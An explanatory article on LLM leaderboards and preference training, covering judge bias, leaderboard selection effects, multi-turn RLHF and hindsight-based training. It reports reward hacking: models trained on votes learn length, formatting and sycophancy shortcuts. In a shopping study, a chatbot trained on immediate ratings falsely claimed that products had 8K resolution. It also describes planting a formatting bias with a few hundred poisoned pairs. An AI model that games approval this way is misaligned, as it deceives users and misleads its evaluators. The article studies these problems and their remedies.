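Biased votes don't necessarily produce a wrong ranking. Remeli and Hardt tested this in *Correct Looks Better* (June 2026) on five benchmarks whose questions have known answers. Models answered in free text, and an LLM judge compared pairs of answers without seeing the solutions. On four of the benchmarks, the Bradley–Terry ranking based on these judgments ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently from the ranking by accuracy. Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family made little difference.

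This was true even though both answers were right or both were wrong in almost 58% of comparisons, so the judge had to rely on something other than correctness. One cue it used was repetition after the final answer. In an experiment on 500 pairs, adding repeated text to an answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. When only one of the two answers was correct, the repetition had no clear effect. Models that repeat themselves also tend to be less accurate, so a judge that penalises repetition still usually favours the better model.

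On the fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, the judge could answer only 4.9% of the questions. This weak judge was more useful for comparing answers, which put 20% of model pairs in the wrong order, than for grading each answer separately as right or wrong, which put 38% of pairs in the wrong order.

These results seem to contradict Feuer and colleagues, who found a correlation of only 0.40 between Arena-Hard and HELM, a large collection of tests with known answers. But that correlation covers eight leading models, which are hard to rank, and the two benchmarks use different questions. Remeli and Hardt used the same questions for both rankings and excluded models with nearly equal accuracy. They also asked the judge which answer it was more confident was *correct*, whereas voters on Arena choose whichever reply they like better. Nobody had trained the models Remeli and Hardt studied to win these comparisons.

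A style bias cancels out of a ranking if it affects all models equally. It changes the order only where models differ more in style than in substance, which is most likely among close competitors. Among the models that Remeli and Hardt compared, differences in accuracy were usually large enough to outweigh differences in style. On Arena's November board, only 24 points separated first place from seventh, less than the roughly 43 points that one standard deviation of extra length would add under the 2024 coefficient.

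The way people vote can also keep length bias small. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 17,676 human votes on how well models play characters in social situations, such as two former colleagues meeting after one has become much more successful. The winning reply was longer in only 51.05% of comparisons, by an average of 14 tokens. Position had a larger effect, as the second reply received 43.6% of votes and the first received 39.2%.

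Several features of the study could explain this. The replies were short and had no rich formatting. At least three trained annotators judged each pair, and they had to justify every choice with specific content from the replies. The guidelines required them to put correctness first and banned vague comments such as "more thorough". The researchers didn't collect quick votes on the same replies, so it isn't clear how much the training and written reasons contributed. They spent $132,400 on annotators, or about $7.50 per vote, while Arena's volunteers vote for free.

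## What happens when models are trained and selected to win votes

In the French votes, a response with one standard deviation more bold text won about 53% of otherwise even contests. A preference that small hardly affects a ranking of models that nobody tuned for it. It matters more once a developer trains a model on the votes, or tests many versions and releases the one that won most often.

### How training turns a slight preference into a habit

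Suppose a chat model can write a reply in two versions that differ only in how much of the text is bold, and that it starts out writing each half the time. Voters choose the bolder version 53% of the time. By Azar and colleagues' formula for the model that DPO aims for, the trained model writes the bolder version 53% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, the same share as the votes. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point, so it writes the bolder version 77% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1 and practically always when $\beta$ is 0.01. RLHF has the same optimum if its reward model learns the voters' preference exactly.

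The formula applies equally to good reasons for a vote, so whether style gains more than substance depends on what the model can already do. Training can only reinforce replies that the model writes. The model can add bold text to any answer, so formatting earns a little extra reward on nearly every prompt, but the model may not produce the correct answer to a hard question in any of its attempts.

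Length was the first shortcut to winning votes that researchers studied closely. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the increase in reward during RLHF came from longer replies. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over models trained without it.

### Planting a bias with a few hundred pairs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested how little data it takes to teach a reward model to prefer formatted replies. They removed every reply with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs of replies that were identical except for this formatting, with the formatted reply marked as preferred. They then gave the reward model 200 new pairs of the same kind and counted how often the formatted reply scored higher.

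| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold reply wins | Reply with list wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The last row corresponds to at most about 500 added pairs. But these win rates don't show how large the formatted reply's advantage was. When two replies have the same content, even a tiny bonus for bold text decides the comparison every time. The planted pairs were also perfectly consistent, whereas real votes are much noisier, and the rest of the data had no formatting to contradict them.

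Zhang and colleagues trained several chat models to see whether the bonus was large enough to matter. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already used plenty of bold text and lists. The model wrote five replies to each prompt, and they used DPO to train it on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies. It used more formatting after training with every reward model they tried, including the one trained without any formatted replies.

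The effect was stronger when the model kept writing new replies for the reward model to score during training. After one round on 20,000 prompts, this method had added about as much formatting as ordinary DPO had on 60,000, and further rounds added more. PPO, the algorithm most associated with RLHF, also added more formatting than ordinary DPO. A model that generates its own training data isn't limited to the examples of the shortcut in a fixed dataset, because it produces more of them as it learns.

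### Taking the shortcut out of the reward model

Deleting every pair that contains formatting is a poor remedy. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it removed 57% of the data, and accuracy on the harder chat questions in RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. A reward model that produces two scores worked better, with one score trained to be uncorrelated with formatting and the other to capture its effect. Using only the first score cut the bold reply's win rate from 89% to 50.5% and the list's from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy on RewardBench.

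That method requires training a new reward model. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits an existing one instead. A typical reward model turns a reply into a long list of numbers, $h$, and scores it with a weighted sum, $w \cdot h + b$. BiasReducer changes only the weights $w$.

1. It learns to recognise seven attributes in $h$, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025).
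2. For each attribute it finds the direction $C$ in which $h$ tends to move as the attribute increases, and removes part of the weights along that direction:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

At $\lambda = 1$, moving along $C$ no longer changes the score. The researchers choose $\lambda$ so that accuracy on ordinary preference data falls by no more than a set amount.

3. For a new set of replies, it applies the edits for the attributes that most influence the scores. It doesn't need to know which replies people preferred.

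To test this, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,000 Arena votes in which the voter rejected a reply that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. On average, five reward models agreed with the voter 32.8% of the time before editing and 50.8% after. A rule that always picked the shorter reply would score 100% on this test, and a coin flip would score 50%, so the increase shows that the edited models rely less on length, but not that they judge better. On RM-Bench-Hard, where the better reply is also the plainer one, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8%.

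The researchers also trained two small chat models with one of the reward models, before and after editing it. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the results:

| Chat model | Reward model used | Average words | Quality (1–10) | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none (before training) | 274 | 4.24 | 0.06 |
| | original | 331 | 4.29 | 0.08 |
| | edited | 285 | 4.53 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none (before training) | 301 | 3.85 | 0.06 |
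| | original | 318 | 4.02 | 0.11 |
| | edited | 291 | 4.01 | 0.03 |

The original reward model made Qwen's replies 21% longer but hardly better. The edited one improved them with little increase in length. For Llama, the edit made replies shorter and less sycophantic without changing their quality. The experiment used the reward model that had improved most on the Arena votes, so other reward models may benefit less from the edit.

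### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement cited an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" (reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, 2025). That version had been tuned to win votes and appeared on Arena's leaderboard under Maverick's name, but developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) that the model's replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. Arena also tested the version that Meta had released. According to AINews, that version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

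In a statement that Willison also quoted, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta said that it experiments with many variants and that this one was "optimized for conversationality". *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, an article on the German news site heise online, noted that Arena had no specific rule against customised versions and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But nothing on the leaderboard showed that the score belonged to a model readers couldn't download.

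The experimental version may well have been more pleasant to talk to, and Arena's voters preferred it. The ranking misled people because they used it to choose a different model, one that had not received that score.

### Picking the best of ten equal models

A developer can raise its score without tuning anything. Suppose it enters ten equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1450, and each gets 1,000 votes. Judging by the intervals on the November leaderboard, a rating based on 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 10 points. By luck alone, the highest of ten such ratings is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the developer can expect its best variant to score about 1465.

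| Equal variants tested | Expected lead of the best, in standard errors | In rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Fifteen points is more than twice the gap between the top two models in November.

If the winning variant gets another 3,000 votes after its release and Arena pools all 4,000, the expected inflation falls from 15 points to about 4. If Arena counts only the new votes, the expected inflation is zero.

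In practice, variants differ in quality, so testing also helps the developer find a better model. If the true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, as large as the standard error, the highest-scoring of ten variants will be about 22 points above the average, and half of that lead will come from better quality rather than luck.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how developers were using private tests. They combined records of about 2 million Arena battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 battles from the site to find unreleased models. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period leading up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard,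 and the study began with a suspicion that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models too rarely.

They then entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who picks the higher score can gain from noise alone. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that is harder to explain by chance.

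The size of the gain is less certain. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, although their summary of the same simulation gives about 100 points from testing 10. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that the figures therefore did not apply to Arena. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

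Arena's figure is close to what luck alone would produce. With 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points above their average by chance. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is plausible only if voters like some variants more than others. Arena considers it legitimate to use its site to find the best variant: "A good benchmark should help people find the best model." This is a fair defence if voters like that variant for its substance. If they like its formatting, the developer has selected for the same shortcuts that training exploits, and new votes won't remove the advantage because the new voters have the same tastes.

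Private tests also give developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Old prompts help predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the value of this data, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with different proportions of it and compared the results with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard. The model won 23.5% of comparisons when trained with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% Arena data, and 49.9% with 70%.

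Arena pointed out that this test involved no human votes, so the result may not carry over to its leaderboard. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed flat or fell slightly, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. But a model can get better at answering Arena requests without learning more facts, so the MMLU scores don't show whether the improvement was useful.

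### What Arena changed

Arena denied having a secret policy, pointing out that it had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. It said any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and promised to state this explicitly in future. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response didn't address the practice of testing dozens of models and publishing only the best score.

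The rules have since changed, but not on that point. The table compares the paper's five recommendations with a 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Singh and colleagues' recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private variant | Only the developer sees the results, and it may withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no stated limit beyond Arena's capacity |
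| Retire the same share of open and proprietary models | No quotas |
| Show models most often where ratings are uncertain | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Public list of models retired from battles |

Under an earlier version, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, the ten highest-rated models had a sampling weight of 3, which gave their developers more data.

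Arena's main answer to lucky scores is a "preliminary" label on models that developers tested before release. In 2025 Arena planned to use the label only after more than ten parallel tests, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The label now applies after any anonymous test, but the policy no longer specifies how many votes are needed to remove it. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before its model's public release must also confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version, a rule that would have covered Llama 4 Maverick.

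### Arena's paying customers

Arena now earns money from the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, which gives AI labs and other businesses detailed analyses of how Arena's users respond to their models. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service's annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, more than three times the December figure. This revenue depends on how much customers use the service and isn't guaranteed to recur.

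When it announced the service, LMArena promised to evaluate all models the same way, whether or not their developers pay. It also promised to reserve a sizable share of battles for public and open-source models, keep important datasets public, and offer flexible prices to nonprofits and open-weight developers. Outsiders can check part of the calculation with the code and votes it publishes. The company also has a commercial reason to be fair, because few companies would pay for evaluations from a site that nobody trusted.

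These commitments address the risk that Arena might favour a customer in the ranking. A customer can still use what it buys to learn what voters reward and train its next model to match. Arena says one purpose of the service is to help labs improve their models, and a lab can raise its rating with better answers or with more appealing formatting.

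## Comparing single replies in conversations that have many turns

Arena's users can keep chatting before they vote, but most don't. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that only 17.76% of prompts from the site's redesigned interface were multi-turn. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. The rest were single exchanges, so the votes on them compared the two models' first replies.

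An opening reply can win a vote and still hurt the rest of the conversation. Training is myopic when it rewards a reply only for the immediate reaction, without accounting for its effect on later turns.

### Two training objectives

Standard preference training treats the conversation so far as a fixed prompt and scores only the next reply. Researchers call this set-up a contextual bandit: the model acts once, receives a reward, and has no influence on what happens next. Let $s$ be the conversation up to the user's latest message and $\pi$ the chat model. Leaving out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, training tries to maximise

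$$J_{\text{single}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|s)}\big[\,r(s, y)\,\big]$$

For a conversation of $H$ turns, with user messages $x_h$ and replies $y_h$, the multi-turn objective is

$$J_{\text{multi}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_H, y_H)\,\big], \qquad y_h \sim \pi(\cdot|s_h), \quad x_{h+1} \sim T(\cdot|s_h, y_h)$$

The single-turn objective takes $s$ from a dataset $D$, so another model may have written the earlier replies. In the multi-turn objective, the model has written all of them, including any mistakes. The term $T$ stands for the user and gives the probability of each possible next message. It has no counterpart in the single-turn objective, where the conversation ends with the reply. The function $r$ scores one reply, while $R$ scores the whole conversation, either by adding up scores for each turn or by a single judgment at the end.

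The multi-turn value of a reply, $Q(s_h, y_h)$, is the average $R$ if the model gives that reply and then carries on as usual. Single-turn training uses $r$ instead. If raters could foresee how each conversation would go, the two would be about equal, and comparing single replies would do little harm. But *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) points out that raters can't easily judge a request for more details without seeing the user's response and what the model then does with it.

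### A clarifying question against a confident guess

Suppose a user asks for a training plan for a 10-kilometre race. One model assumes the user is a healthy beginner with plenty of time and writes an eight-week plan. Another asks when the race is and whether the user has any injuries. A rater scores the first reply 6 out of 10 and the second 2, because the second doesn't include a plan.

On the second turn, the user says that the race is in four weeks and that one knee is bad. The model that guessed deletes half of its plan but keeps the hill sprints, and scores 4. The model that asked writes a four-week plan that spares the knee, and scores 8. The user makes one more correction, and the third-turn scores are 5 and 9.

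The guess scores higher under the single-turn objective (6 to 2 on the first turn), but the question scores higher under the multi-turn objective, whether $R$ is the total (19 to 15) or the quality of the final plan (9 to 5).

Asking isn't always better, though. Suppose the eight-week plan suits a share $q$ of users, who get a result rated 9 straight away, while everyone else ends up with a 5. Asking gets everyone a 9, but the extra effort takes off a point. Guessing scores $5 + 4q$ on average and asking scores 8, so the model should ask only if the guess suits fewer than three quarters of users. The right choice depends on how often the guess is right and how hard a wrong one is to repair, which can't be determined from the two opening replies.

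### How much models lose over several turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one school maths problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user mentions only in later turns that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

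Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90% when the models received the complete instruction at once to 65% when they received it in pieces. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 39%, which is larger than these figures imply even as a relative loss. The models did worse even though they could try again after a wrong answer as long as the user had more to reveal. They tended to propose full solutions too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on their own wrong answers, much like the model that kept the hill sprints.

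Newer models have the same problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and up to 22.4 for the small Qwen3-14B in a similar test of five models. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models that look up documents before answering. The average relative loss was 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages so far, and 16.3% when it used only the latest one.

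Language models played the users in all of these tests. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) instead uses questions from real patients. GPT-5's average score on it fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, but follow-up questions may simply be harder to answer.

*TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by keeping the final question the same. A model answers it once with no earlier turns and once at the end of a conversation of up to eight turns on related topics, and GPT-4.1 judges which reply is better. The question makes sense without the earlier turns, so if a model handles conversations well, its in-conversation reply should win at least half the time. That reply won 47.6% of the time for GPT-5.2, 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat, 34.0% for the open model Olmo 3.1 32B and 53.2% for Qwen 3 8B.

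These figures may overstate the problem because the comparison doesn't correct for length. A model that has already covered part of a subject can reasonably write less, and a judge that favors long replies will score it lower. In a second test, Graf and colleagues corrected for length and compared each model with a fixed opponent. GPT-5.2 won 82.1% of these comparisons when replying within a conversation and 83.5% without one.

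These tests also don't show that myopic rewards cause the losses. Training on few long conversations may also contribute. When Graf and colleagues added 10,000 synthetic conversations to the DPO data for Olmo 3 7B, its win rate against its own single-turn replies rose from 35.0% to 41.2%, although DPO still compared only final replies. Adding 10,000 conversations to an earlier stage, in which the model imitates example replies, raised the win rate more, from 30.1% to 42.9%, but the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 66.7 to 61.4.

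### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters prefer a complete answer that presumes what the user meant over a clarifying question, though they didn't measure this. They propose "double-turn" preferences. If a candidate reply is a question, the annotator answers it, reads the model's next reply, and judges the question by whether that reply gave the answer they wanted. A direct answer wins ties, which discourages needless questions.

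Their experiments used real Google queries, many with more than one valid answer, and simulated annotators. They trained three models to ask clarifying questions, then used DPO to teach them which questions to ask. The labels came either from a reward model trained on single-turn preferences or from the answers that the questions led to. The table shows F1 scores, which measure how well the model's answers matched the ones users expected:

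| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, before DPO | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, DPO with single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, DPO with double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn labels gave the best result every time, while single-turn labels made almost no difference for two of the models. However, the simulated user knew the expected answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded responses that contained it, but the remaining responses could still include hints. On questions with only one valid answer, where there should be little to clarify, asking clarifying questions raised Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9. The researchers conclude that clarifying questions also help models answer clear queries correctly, but hints from the simulated user could explain the increase.

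These models also asked a question every time. Versions that could choose whether to ask a question asked one for roughly 60% of queries and scored only 3 to 4 points higher than models that always answered directly.

### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the same idea to longer tasks. To score a reply, their method simulates the next few turns several times and averages the results:

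$$\text{MR}(y_h) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future turns}}\big[\,R(\text{conversation so far},\, y_h,\, \text{future turns})\,\big]$$

This multiturn-aware reward is an estimate of $Q$. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user, and $R$ combines task success, a penalty for length, and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation is. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between performance and cost.

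In one coding example, a user wanted a function to split a text file into words. The original model assumed that the function should also convert everything to lower case and drop common words, and its code still failed after the user corrected it. CollabLLM first asked what the user required, and its code passed. An LLM judge that saw only the first replies rated the original model's as more helpful. Both first replies scored zero on task success, because the original model's code was wrong and CollabLLM's question contained no code. With a two-turn lookahead, CollabLLM's question scored clearly higher.

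The best results came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with an online version of DPO. Its accuracy on hard maths problems rose from 11.0% to 16.5%, and the share of its programs that passed their tests rose from 9.3% to 13.0%. LLM judges also found the trained models 46.3% more interactive than the best baseline, but the training had rewarded that quality directly.

Wu and colleagues also had 201 crowd workers write documents with an AI assistant. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% faster than those who used the original model. This is better evidence than a simulation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the lookahead, because nobody in the study used a model trained on immediate rewards. Wu and colleagues made that comparison only with simulated users, where the lookahead did better.

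CollabLLM also requests clarification too often. In a separate test, it answered only 72.3% of clear questions directly, down from 90.4% for the original model, though it requested clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%. Some participants complained that it made them repeat information.

### Comparing complete conversations

A judge can compare two complete conversations instead of two replies, so pairwise comparison doesn't have to be myopic. Shani and colleagues built Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) on such comparisons. The current model holds two conversations from the same opening prompt, and a preference model, trained beforehand on labelled pairs, estimates the probability that one is better. As in Nash learning, the goal is a model that no other model beats more than half the time in these comparisons.

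To turn a verdict on a conversation into credit for one reply, MTPO uses a preference-based Q-function. Without its penalty for moving away from the starting model, this is

$$Q_t(s_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,P(\text{this conversation beats another by } \pi_t) \mid s_h, y_h\,\big]$$

In words, it is the chance that the finished conversation wins if the model gives reply $y_h$ now and continues as usual. The rival conversation starts from the opening prompt, not from turn $h$, so a clarifying question can earn credit against conversations in which the model guessed instead. The update is

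$$\pi_{t+1}(y|s) \;\propto\; \mu(y|s)^{\alpha\eta}\;\pi_t(y|s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\;e^{\eta Q_t(s,y)}$$

where $\mu$ is the starting model, $\alpha$ controls how strongly training holds the model to it, and $\eta$ is the step size. If $\eta$ is 2 and two replies lead to wins 70% and 50% of the time, one update makes the better reply about 1.5 times as likely relative to the other, ignoring the pull of $\mu$. Shani and colleagues proved that repeated updates converge to the equilibrium.

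They tested the method on simulated lessons in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model, with Google's Gemini Ultra as the judge. With 3-billion-parameter models, RLHF on whole conversations beat ordinary single-turn RLHF in 82% of comparisons, and a variant of MTPO beat whole-conversation RLHF in 86%. With 770-million-parameter models, the figures were 55% and 71%. In the single-turn method, the judge rated each reply by its expected effect on the whole conversation, which worked less well than showing the judge the whole conversation.

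In a second test, a model sold cars to simulated customers. Training it with MTPO on preferences between finished conversations gave an average price score of 58.6, about the same as the 58.4 from training directly on the sale price. The results are encouraging, but the models were small even for 2024 and no people took part.

### REFUEL

MTPO needs a second network to estimate the value of each point in a conversation, which takes a lot of memory. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, avoid this with a method called REFUEL:

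1. The current model $\pi_t$ talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn $h$.
2. It writes two replies to the same message, $y$ and $y'$, and continues both conversations to the end.
3. A reward model scores the finished conversations as $R$ and $R'$.
4. Training adjusts the new model $\pi$ to minimise

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(y|s_h)}{\pi_t(y|s_h)} - \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(y'|s_h)}{\pi_t(y'|s_h)} - (R - R')\right)^2$$

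The loss has the same form as CDPO's, but it uses the difference in how the two conversations turned out instead of the price that a rater would pay. In the running example, the question led to a plan worth 9 and the guess to one worth 5, so $R - R'$ is 4. With $\eta$ at 0.25, the training target is to make the question 2.7 times as likely as before, relative to the guess. The difference between a single pair of conversations is noisy, but the average of many such differences equals the difference in $Q$.

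REFUEL also changes which conversations the model learns from. A common shortcut is to train only on the last turn of recorded conversations, where the earlier replies came from another model. The trained model then has to continue from its own replies, which it never practised. Gao and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing REFUEL with REBEL, a single-turn method that uses the same squared loss. The table shows win rates against the original Llama 3 8B model, with GPT-4 as the judge:

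| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, last turn of recorded conversations | 51.6% | 45.4% | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| REBEL, last turn of its own conversations | 55.2% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL, first round | 54.6% | 57.8% | 59.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no extra training | 70.4% | 61.0% | 55.4% | 61.2% |

Training on the model's own conversations raised the average win rate by 7.5 points, and looking ahead from every turn added another 2.1. The second gain is less certain because, with 500 test conversations, the win rate for each turn has a margin of error of about 4 points. The much larger Llama model was still better on average, and REFUEL beat it only on the fourth and fifth turns.

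Other fixes change what the model reads rather than the reward. Handa and Azad found that restating the user's earlier messages almost closed the gap for some document-search systems. Li and colleagues list three further approaches from recent work: reinforcement learning with a planned sequence of training tasks, resetting the context during a conversation, and adding a step that works out what the user wants.

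### Labels, credit and simulated users

Feedback on whole conversations takes a lot of work to collect. Two five-turn conversations can supply up to five comparisons of single replies but only one comparison of conversations, and the rater has to read all ten replies to make it. Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, suggest learning as much as possible from plentiful short-term feedback and using scarce long-term feedback to adjust the result. In an example they constructed, short-term feedback was enough to learn 49 of a model's 50 parameters, which cut the long-term data needed by about 98%. The reduction would be much smaller if the model learned mostly the wrong things from short-term feedback.

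A verdict on a whole conversation also doesn't show which reply decided it. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when given the complete instruction. They replaced one earlier reply at a time with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model redo everything after it. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. On average, though, 58% of replacements changed nothing and 11% made the result worse, and a reply's distance from the end was almost no help in predicting its importance. Some of the improvement came from trying again, but in a smaller test on one model, replacing a reply raised scores about 8 points more than rerunning the conversation unchanged.

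REFUEL assigns credit to a reply by changing it and seeing how the conversation ends. This requires users to repeat the same conversation, which real people won't do thousands of times, so MTPO, REFUEL and CollabLLM all used simulated users for training. Simulated users can be too cooperative. Laban and colleagues designed theirs to supply all the necessary information by the end of the conversation, so they expect performance to drop more with real users.

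In training, a cooperative simulator makes questions look less burdensome than they are, because the simulated user never gets annoyed or leaves. If a question in the running example took 3 points of effort from the user instead of 1, the model should ask only when its guess would suit fewer than a quarter of users, rather than fewer than three quarters. Even a real user who rates the whole conversation usually does so before trying the training plan.

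## When immediate approval and later outcomes diverge

A runner who rates a training plan before the first run is guessing how well it will work, and much of that guess depends on how the chat model described the plan. If the model says the plan is safe for a bad knee, the rating will probably go up whether or not the plan is safe.

### Rating a prediction

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe this problem with two quantities. Let $s$ stand for the facts that decide how advice turns out, such as whether a TV has the resolution a customer needs. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, which affects what they buy, and let $U(s, z)$ be the value they end up with. An immediate rating reflects the foresight value:

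$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot|z)}\big[\,U(s, z)\,\big]$$

Here $b(\cdot|z)$ is what the customer believes about the facts, which depends on what the chatbot said. The hindsight value uses a distribution $P$ that doesn't depend on the conversation:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[\,U(s, z)\,\big]$$

A chatbot can raise the foresight value just by making the customer more optimistic, but to raise the hindsight value it has to lead the customer to a better decision.

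Suppose a customer needs an 8K TV and the shop has none. Buying nothing is worth 0, buying an unsuitable TV is worth −1, and buying a suitable one at the best price would be worth 1. If the shop's chatbot admits that no TV qualifies, the customer leaves, and the foresight value (what the customer expects) and hindsight value (what the customer gets) are both 0. If it falsely claims that one does and the customer is 95% sure it's telling the truth, the foresight value is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$, but the customer buys an unsuitable TV, so the hindsight value is −1. Training on immediate ratings rewards the false claim, even if nobody intended to train a dishonest chatbot.

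### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop of this kind. Each customer chose among three products, each with a price and eight other features. The chatbot could see all the features, while the customer had to ask about them. If the customer bought a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Spending \$1,500 when \$1,000 would have been enough scored 0.67.

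Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and also judged which of two conversations was better. In ordinary training, it judged as soon as the customer had decided. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it judged after being shown how the purchase had turned out. The two methods differ only in the information the judge has when it compares the conversations.

The table shows results for a chatbot based on Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction and true utility both on a scale from −1 to 1:

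| Training method | When the judge voted | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The chatbot trained on immediate votes achieved almost perfect satisfaction but left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one example, it falsely told a customer that two of the products had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did. Training with PPO did more harm than training with DPO, perhaps because a model that keeps writing new replies during training finds more ways to please the judge, as in the experiments on formatting.

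Liang and colleagues then tested two Llama 3 8B chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each person received a requirement, asked one of the chatbots about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product. The study counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate votes | Trained with hindsight |
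|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

If these ratings were normally distributed with the spreads that Liang and colleagues report, the first chatbot's win rate in random pairings would be about 51% on immediate ratings and about 29% on hindsight ratings. An A/B test that ended at the moment of purchase would have shown the two chatbots to be roughly equal.

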